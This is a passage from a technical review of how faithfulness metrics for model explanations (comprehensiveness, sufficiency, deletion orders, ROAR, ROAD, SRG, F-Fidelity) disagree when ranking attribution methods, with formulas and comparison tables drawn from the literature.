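Part of their argument against measurement error is weaker. They say that because each reconstruction reproduces its original metric exactly, the metrics must differ in what they define and not in how well they measure it. But a teacher can mark two exams without error, and both can still be imperfect tests of the same ability. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could likewise both be partial measures of how fully an explanation captures the model's behaviour on an input. Their errors would be systematic, with comprehensiveness missing redundant evidence and sufficiency undervaluing evidence that works only in combination.

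This objection has a result in logic behind it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, study two kinds of explanation. A "Why?" explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. (Smallest here means that no feature can be dropped from the set.) A "Why Not?" explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed. If we count an output of 1.0 as the prediction, the two models have these explanations:

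| Model | "Why?" explanations | "Why Not?" explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OR | $\{x_1,x_3\}$, $\{x_1,x_4\}$, $\{x_2,x_3\}$, $\{x_2,x_4\}$ | $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\{x_3,x_4\}$ |
| AND | $\{x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4\}$ | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$, $\{x_4\}$ |

On the OR model, every "Why?" explanation shares a feature with every "Why Not?" explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds and that each complete list determines the other. Each list consists of all the smallest sets that share at least one feature with every set in the other list. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) illustrates the result with a model where the only "Why?" explanation is a pair of features and each feature in the pair is a "Why Not?" explanation by itself. The two kinds of explanation thus contain the same information about the model, which makes it hard to argue that they concern unrelated properties.

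However, the result is about complete lists, and a rationale is a single set of features. A two-feature rationale can be one of the OR model's "Why?" explanations or one of its "Why Not?" explanations, but not both. Even if there is one complete set of facts about the model, a short explanation must leave some out, and researchers can reasonably differ about which to keep.

Combining the metrics doesn't avoid this choice, because someone has to set their weights. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) scores a set of features by a weighted sum of two gaps, where lower is better. The gap between the original output and the output with only those features has weight $\alpha$. The gap between the empty input's output and the output without those features has weight $1-\alpha$. On the OR model, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ scores $1-\alpha$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ scores 0.3 for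 any $\alpha$, so $\{x_1,x_3\}$ scores better only if $\alpha$ is above 0.7. On the AND model, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ scores better only if $\alpha$ is below 0.3. The combined score can find features that either test alone would miss, but on both models only the whole input makes both gaps zero, and the whole input is useless as a short explanation.

The open-meaning view carries its own risk, because it could excuse any bad metric as a measure of something else. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what replaces a deleted feature, could count either as part of the meaning or as a source of error. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in the idea of a missing feature and holds that no single definition of sufficiency captures everything a model does.

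The two accounts make different predictions in some cases. If a disagreement comes from random replacement values, averaging over more of them should reduce it. If it comes from a network's erratic response to masked text, training on masked text should lessen it. Neither remedy would remove a disagreement that comes from redundancy or joint necessity in what the model has learned.

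## Comparisons of metric rankings on trained models

The OR and AND models prove that metrics can conflict, but trained networks may behave like neither. To find out how often metrics disagree in practice, researchers score the same explanations with several metrics and compare the rankings.

### Rankings on the seven ERASER datasets

DeYoung and colleagues scored attention weights, gradients, LIME and random rankings on each of their seven datasets. The table below lists the four from best to worst on each metric. It also shows how well each classifier did its task, measured by accuracy for CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and by F1 for the others. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, and 1 is perfect.)

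The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For $n$ methods without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, the formula is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On film reviews, gradients and attention swap second and third place. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

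| Dataset | Classifier | Order by comprehensiveness | Order by sufficiency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | Gradients, LIME, random, attention | Gradients, LIME, random, attention | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | LIME, gradients, attention, random | LIME, random, attention, gradients | 0.2 |
| Film reviews | 0.970 | LIME, gradients, attention, random | LIME, attention, gradients, random | 0.8 |
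| FEVER | 0.870 | LIME, gradients, attention, random | LIME, attention and random (tied), gradients | 0.3 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | LIME, gradients, attention, random | LIME, attention, gradients, random | 0.8 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | LIME, gradients, attention, random | LIME, attention, random, gradients | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | LIME, gradients, attention, random | LIME, gradients, random, attention | 0.8 |

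Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention beats gradients on sufficiency on five. LIME ranks first on both metrics on six datasets, and gradients rank first on both on the seventh, Evidence Inference. Disagreement can therefore be common in the middle of a ranking and absent at the top, and a correlation doesn't show where in the ranking the disagreement lies. On BoolQ the correlation is only 0.2, even though LIME ranks first on both metrics.

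LIME often leads by a wide margin. On FEVER, for example, its comprehensiveness is 0.212 and the next best is 0.059. This may be partly because LIME, like both metrics, runs the classifier on altered texts. The gaps between gradients and attention are much smaller. Attention has better sufficiency than gradients on five of the seven datasets, but only by 0.009 to 0.015, and DeYoung and colleagues give no margins of error. A fair coin lands heads at least five times in seven 23 per cent of the time, so attention's advantage on sufficiency could be chance.

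In discussing these results, DeYoung and colleagues mention that gradients and LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness, but not that attention often beats gradients on sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies both metrics to large language models, cites the comprehensiveness result as a reason for using LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP. The sufficiency results also support choosing LIME over attention, since LIME scored better on every dataset.

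Three of the classifiers barely perform their task. On BoolQ, which has only two possible answers, the F1 of 0.471 is about what guessing would give, and all four comprehensiveness scores are between 0 and 0.028. When a classifier has learned so little, no ranking of the words can identify evidence that it uses reliably. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which checks both metrics on deliberately uninformative data, describes poorly performing models as an under-researched case. The only perfect correlation in the table is on Evidence Inference, which has the weakest classifier by F1, so agreement between metrics doesn't guarantee that there was anything to explain. On the four datasets with better classifiers, LIME still ranks first every time, and attention beats gradients on sufficiency in three of the four.

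### Reliability tests from psychology

A ranking based on averages over a dataset may not hold for individual inputs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with tests that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire or exam gives consistent results. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it identified 86 per cent of the test images correctly. They then produced heatmaps for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods:

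- sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel;
- gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value;
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the network and gives no negative scores;
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

For comparison, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network at all.

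They scored the heatmaps by AOPC, in both MoRF and LeRF order, and by a single-pixel correlation. For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels. For the correlation, they replaced 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time and correlated the pixels' attribution scores with the resulting falls in output. They ran every test twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours.

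MoRF and LeRF gave opposite rankings. In MoRF order, gradient × input ranked first when pixels were replaced with the average colour, DeepSHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours, and the edge detector ranked low. In LeRF order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third, and gradient × input came last.

A reversal like this usually doesn't show which metric is wrong. Here, though, the edge detector's success on the LeRF score is good evidence against that score, at least on this network, because a map made without the network can reflect what the network relied on only by luck.

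Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like maps give low scores to large plain areas, and replacing those areas first removes little information. The second is that gradient × input and DeepSHAP assign negative scores, so LeRF deletes the evidence against the predicted class first, which should raise the output. But the predicted class already had a probability above 0.99 on 59 per cent of the images, so the output could hardly rise. In LeRF order, both methods did worse than random deletion overall, but better on the 1,600 images where the probability was at most 0.8.

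### What the three checks measure

Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as an examiner who marks all the attribution methods, with the metric as the marking scheme. They then ask three questions:

1. Do the images rank the methods in the same order? (Inter-rater reliability.)
2. Do the methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image? (Inter-method reliability.)
3. Do two metrics give similar scores to the same method's heatmaps across images? (Internal consistency.)

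The first check uses Krippendorff's alpha. Write $D_o$ for the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ for the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are some of the results:

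| AOPC order and replacement | 20 pixels | 60 pixels | 100 pixels | 100 pixels, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, average colour | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| MoRF, random colours | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, average colour | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| LeRF, random colours | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The highest alpha is 0.48, which means the images' rankings still differ by about half as much as random rankings would. The single-pixel correlation has lower alphas, between 0.04 and 0.18.

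Alpha rises with the number of deleted pixels in every row, which is an argument for averaging over a longer range, but a more consistent ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Part of the 0.48 comes from the edge detector's consistently low rank, and without the edge detector alpha drops to 0.37. A bad metric that consistently ranked the edge detector first would also raise alpha. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) apply the first two checks to a different family of metrics and also treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid metric.

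A low alpha also doesn't prove that the metric is faulty, because different methods may really be better at explaining different images. Scores varied by class, for example, and heatmaps of frogs did better than average in MoRF order and worse in LeRF order. Whatever the cause, the method with the best average score is a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular image. The averages were very precise because they covered 10,000 images, but that precision doesn't help with choosing a heatmap for a single image.

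On the second check, the average correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel metric to 0.67 for MoRF. Tomsett and colleagues count a high correlation as a sign of reliability, but it also means that some images get high scores whichever method produced the heatmap. We would expect this if each image has its own limits on the scores it can get, as Edin and colleagues found for texts, so the 0.67 may mostly reflect those limits rather than the explanations.

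The third check gave these Spearman correlations across images:

| Metrics compared | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and MoRF | 0.00 (DeepSHAP) | 0.34 (sensitivity) |
| Single-pixel correlation and LeRF | −0.22 (deep Taylor) | −0.09 (DeepSHAP and edge detector) |
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.11 (edge detector) | 0.77 (DeepSHAP) |
| MoRF with each replacement | 0.57 (edge detector) | 0.77 (DeepSHAP) |

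Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't all measure the same thing. But the signs of the correlations are ambiguous, because a high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order, and the paper doesn't mention reversing either score. If the correlations use raw scores, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that MoRF and LeRF strongly disagree, because DeepSHAP tends to do badly on LeRF for the images where it does well on MoRF. One likely reason is that some predictions are fragile, so deleting pixels in any order lowers the output. With raw scores, the negative correlations in the second row would mean weak agreement.

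Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they say their results don't apply to saliency metrics in general. They show that these metrics can be unreliable and recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own models and data.

### More networks and datasets

Later comparisons are much broader. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of an image classifier and a dataset, drawn from six networks and four datasets. They deleted pixels in both MoRF and LeRF order, giving 26 test cases, and ranked the methods by the area under the network's accuracy curve. On nine of the combinations, they compared rankings by Spearman's correlation and called a value above 0.8 strong.

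| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of deletion (MoRF or LeRF) | 9 | 0 |

Only the last row compares two metrics on the same network and images. The other two rows may partly reflect real differences, since a method can suit one network better than another. The threshold is also strict. With eight methods, swapping only first and fourth place gives a correlation of 0.79, which doesn't count as strong. The zero in the last row therefore means that no pair of rankings was nearly identical. Some of the nine correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8.

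Chance variation during training doesn't seem to explain the differences. Duan and colleagues saved one network at four points in its training and found almost the same rankings each time, especially at the last three. However, snapshots of one training run have much more in common than networks trained from different random starts. They also tried ROAD, a way of filling in deleted pixels designed to make MoRF and LeRF rankings agree, but it produced no strong correlation either in the four cases they tested.

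Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one score per method, based on how often it beats each other method. The difference between two methods' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other, so a method that scores 3 points higher wins about 19 times in 20.

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLift | 1.08 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | −0.05 |
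| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Deconvolution ranks last by a gap of 3, so it must have been near the bottom in nearly every test case. The first two methods are nearly tied, as are the fourth, fifth and sixth. As in ERASER, the choice of metric matters most for methods of similar quality, although here the metrics identify the worst method more easily than the best.

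### Two groups of metrics that disagree

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, and the others measure how stable or simple an explanation is. The study covered photographs, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds (which represent an object by points on its surface), with three networks and three datasets for each type of input.

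To measure agreement about one method, they tested whether the ranks that the metrics gave it varied significantly less than random ranks would. They used a significance level of 0.1, at which about 10 per cent of random rankings would pass. On photographs, Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP passed in a large majority of cases. Four other methods, including DeepLIFT and input × gradient, passed in only about 27 per cent. These figures cover all three kinds of metric, so agreement among the faithfulness metrics alone could be higher or lower. Disagreement depended much more on the attribution method than on the network or dataset.

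Klein and colleagues also publish each method's rank on each metric. Here are five of the 14 methods they tested on point clouds, where 1 is the best rank:

| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| LIME | 6 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Raw attention | 14 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
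| Attention rollout | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Relevance-weighted attention | 13 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The first five metrics remove or restore parts of the input in order of importance, and all five rank the three attention methods last. ROAD and infidelity rank the same three in the top four. Raw attention's ranks on the 11 faithfulness metrics have a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with 4.0 for random ranks from 1 to 14, so they vary more than random ranks would. Better averaging won't resolve this disagreement, because it is between two groups of metrics.

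Across all 14 methods, the published insertion and deletion ranks have a correlation of 0.68, mostly because of the attention methods at the bottom. Among the other 11 methods, the correlation is only 0.36. Unlike in ERASER, the metrics also disagree on first place. LIME is first on insertion and sixth on deletion, while guided backpropagation is first on deletion and eighth on insertion.

Attention methods work only on Transformers, one of the three types of network in each group, so their averages cover fewer networks than those of the other methods. If removing points affects a Transformer less than it affects the other networks, attention could rank low on the deletion metrics because of the network rather than the heatmaps. Comparing all the methods on Transformers alone would test this.

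### When metrics share their edited inputs

The five metrics on one side aren't necessarily right just because they outnumber the two on the other, since the five are not independent. Deletion and pixel flipping, for example, both remove the highest-scored parts first, so they run the network on similar altered inputs. If the network responds strangely to those inputs, both scores will be wrong in the same way and still agree. Their correlation on point clouds is 0.75, while the correlation between deletion and ROAD, which fills in the removed parts differently, is −0.38.

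Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, which compares 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. Some metrics correlated so highly that the researchers consider them potentially redundant.

Klein and colleagues propose using many metrics and reporting each method's average rank together with the spread of its ranks. Reporting the spread improves on the average alone because it reveals disagreements like the one over attention. But the average still weights every metric equally, so adding a sixth variant of deletion would lower attention's average rank without adding much new evidence.

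Shared inputs may also explain a result on tabular data, where each input is a row of features such as a person's age and income. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five datasets, using a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. They combined three attribution methods with four baselines (the reference values that stand for a missing feature) and added random explanations. The three metrics were:

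- PGI, the prediction gap on important features, which adds noise to the top k;
- ABC, the area under an ablation curve, which perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance;
- BND, the bottleneck distance, which doesn't perturb the input but compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the others and prefers the set closest to the rest.

Barr and colleagues computed Spearman's correlation and two versions of Kendall's, and report "little consensus" between the metrics. But in their list of the top three explanations, PGI and ABC have the same three in the same order on all five datasets, and only BND differs. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that BND has no built-in definition of a faithful explanation. If most of the candidates were bad, it would probably rank a bad one first. Its disagreement with PGI and ABC is therefore weak evidence against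 them.

The match between PGI and ABC also needs caution, because both perturb the most important features and some agreement is expected. The printed list may also contain a mistake. Barr and colleagues count 24 appearances of the most common baseline, but the list contains 26, and their totals for the other baselines don't all match either. They also report differences between PGI and ABC in the full rankings, which would again put the disagreement below the top places.

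They also show that PGI's rankings can change with k. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, they explained the neural network using Integrated Gradients with five different baselines. The best baseline according to PGI was one drawn from the opposite class for k up to 11, one drawn from the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature for larger k. Three of the five baselines could therefore rank first, depending on the choice of k, which Barr and colleagues point out has no theoretical justification.

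Even if metrics that use different inputs agreed completely, they might not define faithfulness in the right way. Shanklin and colleagues argue that measuring a metric's reliability doesn't establish that its definition is right.

### Evidence from language models

Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reports conflicts for text classifiers too. Lan and colleagues found opposite rankings of Attention Rollout and AtMan on large language models.

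A larger comparison concerns explanations that a model writes in ordinary sentences, which are not attributions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness tests to such explanations. Each test gives a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, so the study reports how often the verdicts differ instead of a rank correlation. These are the results for four models on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions:

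| Model | Verdicts that differ | Faithful on the first test only | Faithful on the second test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51 per cent | 95 | 63 |
| Llama 70B | 54 per cent | 131 | 37 |
| Llama 8B | 52 per cent | 117 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 per cent | 74 | 37 |

Two tests can give different verdicts simply because one is stricter, so these disagreement rates may be less bad than they look next to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. If both tests ranked the explanations identically and the second had a higher pass mark, some explanations would pass only the first test and none would pass only the second. Strictness could account for a good part of the disagreement on Llama 70B, where 131 explanations passed only the first test and 37 passed only the second. It explains much less on GPT-4o mini, where the counts were 95 and 63, so the two tests must often have ranked that model's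 explanations differently.

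## Experiments that change one step of the deletion procedure

Two published metrics usually differ in several steps, such as what replaces a deleted feature, the order of deletion and the amount deleted. A researcher can find out which step causes a disagreement by keeping the model and the attributions fixed and changing one step at a time.

### What replaces a deleted pixel

An image classifier needs a complete image, so researchers must replace any pixel they delete. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with different replacements, including zeros, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels from the same area. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. Tomsett and colleagues saw a smaller version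 of this when they tried two replacement colours and a different method scored best with each.

In a linear model, the way a feature is changed can also affect which feature matters more. Suppose the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ matters more. Subtracting 0.1 from a feature lowers the output by 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Gradient × input ranks the features correctly for the first test, and the plain gradient ranks them correctly for the second.

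Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the best explanation method depends on how the pixels are edited. When zeros replace the pixels, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (blanking out one part at a time) get the best possible deletion score. When random noise is added to the pixels instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, do best. Linear models have no interactions between features, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't conflict on them if both use the same edits. Changing the edit can therefore cause disagreement even without interactions.

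Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 replacements, but this isn't a good reason to prefer insertion. Picard and colleagues measured how far each edited image was from real images in the network's internal representation. Images far from real ones contributed 80 per cent of the insertion score, while images close to real ones contributed 80 per cent of the deletion score. Picard and colleagues suspect that insertion mostly gives high scores to heatmaps that quickly turn a strange image into a recognisable one, whatever the replacement.

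They also found that the replacements that removed the most evidence produced the strangest images. Their own replacement, an image generated to give zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer, improves this trade-off, but researchers have to generate it separately for each network.

### A score that uses both orders of deletion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked several attribution methods in 40 set-ups, using 100 ImageNet images. The set-ups combined five replacements, four ways of dividing the image (into 25 to 5,000 regions) and two versions of ResNet-50. They produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. Here is how three of the methods ranked with two of the replacements:

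| Replacement | MoRF ranking | LeRF ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
| Pixels painted in by an image generator | Layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients |

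Changing the replacement swaps the MoRF and LeRF rankings, so either Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation can win in either order.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how quickly the output falls under random deletion. Let $R$ be the area under the random-deletion curve. In most-relevant-first (MoRF) order, an attribution can improve on random deletion by at most $R$, because the area under its own curve can't go below zero. In least-relevant-first (LeRF) order, it can improve by at most $1-R$. A harsh replacement for the deleted regions makes $R$ small, so even good attributions can hardly beat random deletion in MoRF order. A gentle replacement makes $R$ large, which causes the same problem in LeRF order.

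The results fit this account. As $R$ increased, the methods' MoRF curves differed more (a correlation of 0.88) and their LeRF curves differed less (−0.92). The most common ranking was the same for both orders, which suggests that the two scores share a signal that an unsuitable replacement can hide.

Their remedy is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which adds the two improvements over random deletion:

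$$\text{SRG} = (A_{\text{LeRF}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{MoRF}}) = A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$$

With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 distinct rankings, which differed in the order of methods ranked next to each other or near the bottom. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the standard deviation across set-ups was about 0.02 with SRG, compared with 0.10 with MoRF and 0.11 with LeRF.

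Cancelling $R$ explains why the scores are steadier, but not why the rankings are. Within one set-up, $R$ is the same for every method, so subtracting it can't change their ranking. The rankings are probably steadier because whichever deletion order separates the methods more also has more influence on the sum.

SRG replaces the conflicting MoRF and LeRF scores with a single score that depends less on the set-up, but it doesn't make the two agree. Picard and colleagues tested SRG with more attribution methods and replacements and report that it did not entirely remove the dependence on the replacement.

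The 40 set-ups also don't isolate the effect of the replacement, because the number of regions and the network vary too. Blücher and colleagues measured how much each choice changed $R$. The replacement had the largest effect (0.188), followed by the number of regions (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037).

The replacement used in the test can also favour attribution methods that use the same one. Shapley values, for example, are computed with a replacement for missing regions. When Blücher and colleagues filled the deleted regions from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same kind of filling had an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with the average colour had 0.40. Both scored higher than layer-wise relevance propagation, at 0.35, so the matching replacement accounts for only part of their lead.

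### Retraining, and what the shape of the mask gives away

In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, a researcher deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and records its accuracy. The researcher must train another network for each attribution method and each amount deleted. A large drop in accuracy means that the deleted pixels held information about the class that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels, whether or not the original network used that information.

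Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem, which is that a retrained network can use the location of the deleted pixels as a clue. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the deleted pixels form a blank patch on that side. The retrained network can get the answer from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

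Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask (the pattern of deleted pixels) and $x'$ for the edited image. With $I$ for mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, Rong and colleagues split the information available to the network into three parts:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The first part is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is what the shape of the mask reveals about the class. The third can cancel the second only if the edited image hides the mask. When every deleted pixel has the same colour, the network can easily detect which pixels are missing, so the third part is nearly zero.

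One experiment tested how much the mask reveals by training a network on the masks alone, without the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, this network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

They therefore fill each gap with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, and a little random noise makes the filled pixels harder to recognise. They compared this with a constant colour on eight attribution methods, using Spearman's rank correlation:

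| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Weighted average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Unlike SRG, this repair makes two metrics agree more. In the retrained tests, when a constant colour filled the gaps, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients came last of four related methods in MoRF order and first in LeRF order. With the new filling, it came first in both. A correlation of 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement. With eight methods, it means that a method's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about two places, compared with just over three for unrelated rankings.

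Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage through the mask may cause much of the inconsistency. That is plausible for retrained networks, but agreement improved almost as much without retraining, when the network could not learn what the masks reveal. The new filling probably also helps by producing more natural images.

Since retraining now makes little difference to the rankings, they recommend skipping it and call the resulting method ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

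ROAD has worked less well in other tests, including those by Duan and colleagues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that blurring a heatmap, or spreading its highest scores over neighbouring pixels, lowers accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons. Lower accuracy counts as a better score in MoRF order, so these operations usually improve the heatmap's score without adding any information about the network. Hiding the mask therefore doesn't stop its shape from affecting the result.

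### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed the same random words with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Using a mask symbol or blocking attention to the words reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, setting a word's internal vector to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using a mask symbol did.

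They then trained BERT on a second copy of each text that kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

This experiment used random deletions, so it doesn't show whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree better after such training. Hase and colleagues' scores for eight explanation methods do allow a check. Ranking the methods by their average score on each metric gives these correlations between the two rankings:

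| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| BoolQ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| FEVER | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MultiRC | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose on one dataset, stayed the same on another and fell on three. The training evidently made the classifiers more robust without making the metrics agree more. The high correlations call for some caution, because five of the eight methods search for a good explanation separately for each metric. The other three (LIME, Integrated Gradients and Anchors) give 15 pairs of methods to compare across the five datasets. With ordinary training, the metrics disagreed on only one pair, Anchors and LIME on SNLI, where Anchors scored better on sufficiency and LIME scored better on comprehensiveness. With masked training, LIME scored better on both. Hase and colleagues computed new explanations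 for the retrained models, so the change in scoring isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train a separate copy of the model for the evaluation and also change how much they remove. The procedure is to:

1. copy the model and train the copy further on inputs with random parts masked, up to a fixed share of the input;
2. remove a random part of the rationale, never exceeding that share;
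3. record the fall in accuracy;
4. do the same with the features outside the rationale.

To test this, they took one explanation at a time and made increasingly noisy copies of it, so that they knew which copies should rank higher. The table shows how well the MoRF and LeRF rankings of these copies agreed over the full range of rationale lengths. (Zheng and colleagues report perfect agreement as −1. The signs here are reversed, so that 1 means perfect agreement.)

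| Data and explanation | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor readings, Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | Not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

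The "random partial removal" column uses the original model, without extra training. On CIFAR-100 with squared SmoothGrad, removing less was enough to produce full agreement. Grad-CAM needed both the extra training and the stricter limit on removal. The disagreement for Grad-CAM came from MoRF, which tended to rank the noisier copies higher, while LeRF matched the known order perfectly even with plain deletion.

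Plain deletion already worked perfectly on the film-review sentences, and the results on BoolQ were similar. Zheng and colleagues think this is because text models handle missing words better, and they recommend the simpler metrics for such models. But the test compares an explanation with a noisy copy, which is usually worse in every respect, so good metrics should agree about it. The test doesn't cover comparisons between two attribution methods, which may each be better in a different respect.

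F-Fidelity also reduces the advantage of long rationales. Suppose ten tokens matter, and the researcher always removes five random tokens from the rationale. If the rationale contains only those ten tokens, all five removed tokens are important, but if it contains those ten and 40 others, only one is on average. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score rises until the rationale covers the most important group of features and eventually falls as the rationale gets longer.

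Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity describes a fine-tuned copy, not the model people use. The objection doesn't apply to Hase and colleagues' approach if people use the model trained on masked texts.

### Replacement and output in large language models

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and compare two ways of editing the text. One deletes the words outside the rationale. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate the class. They report win rates against random word sets, as before.

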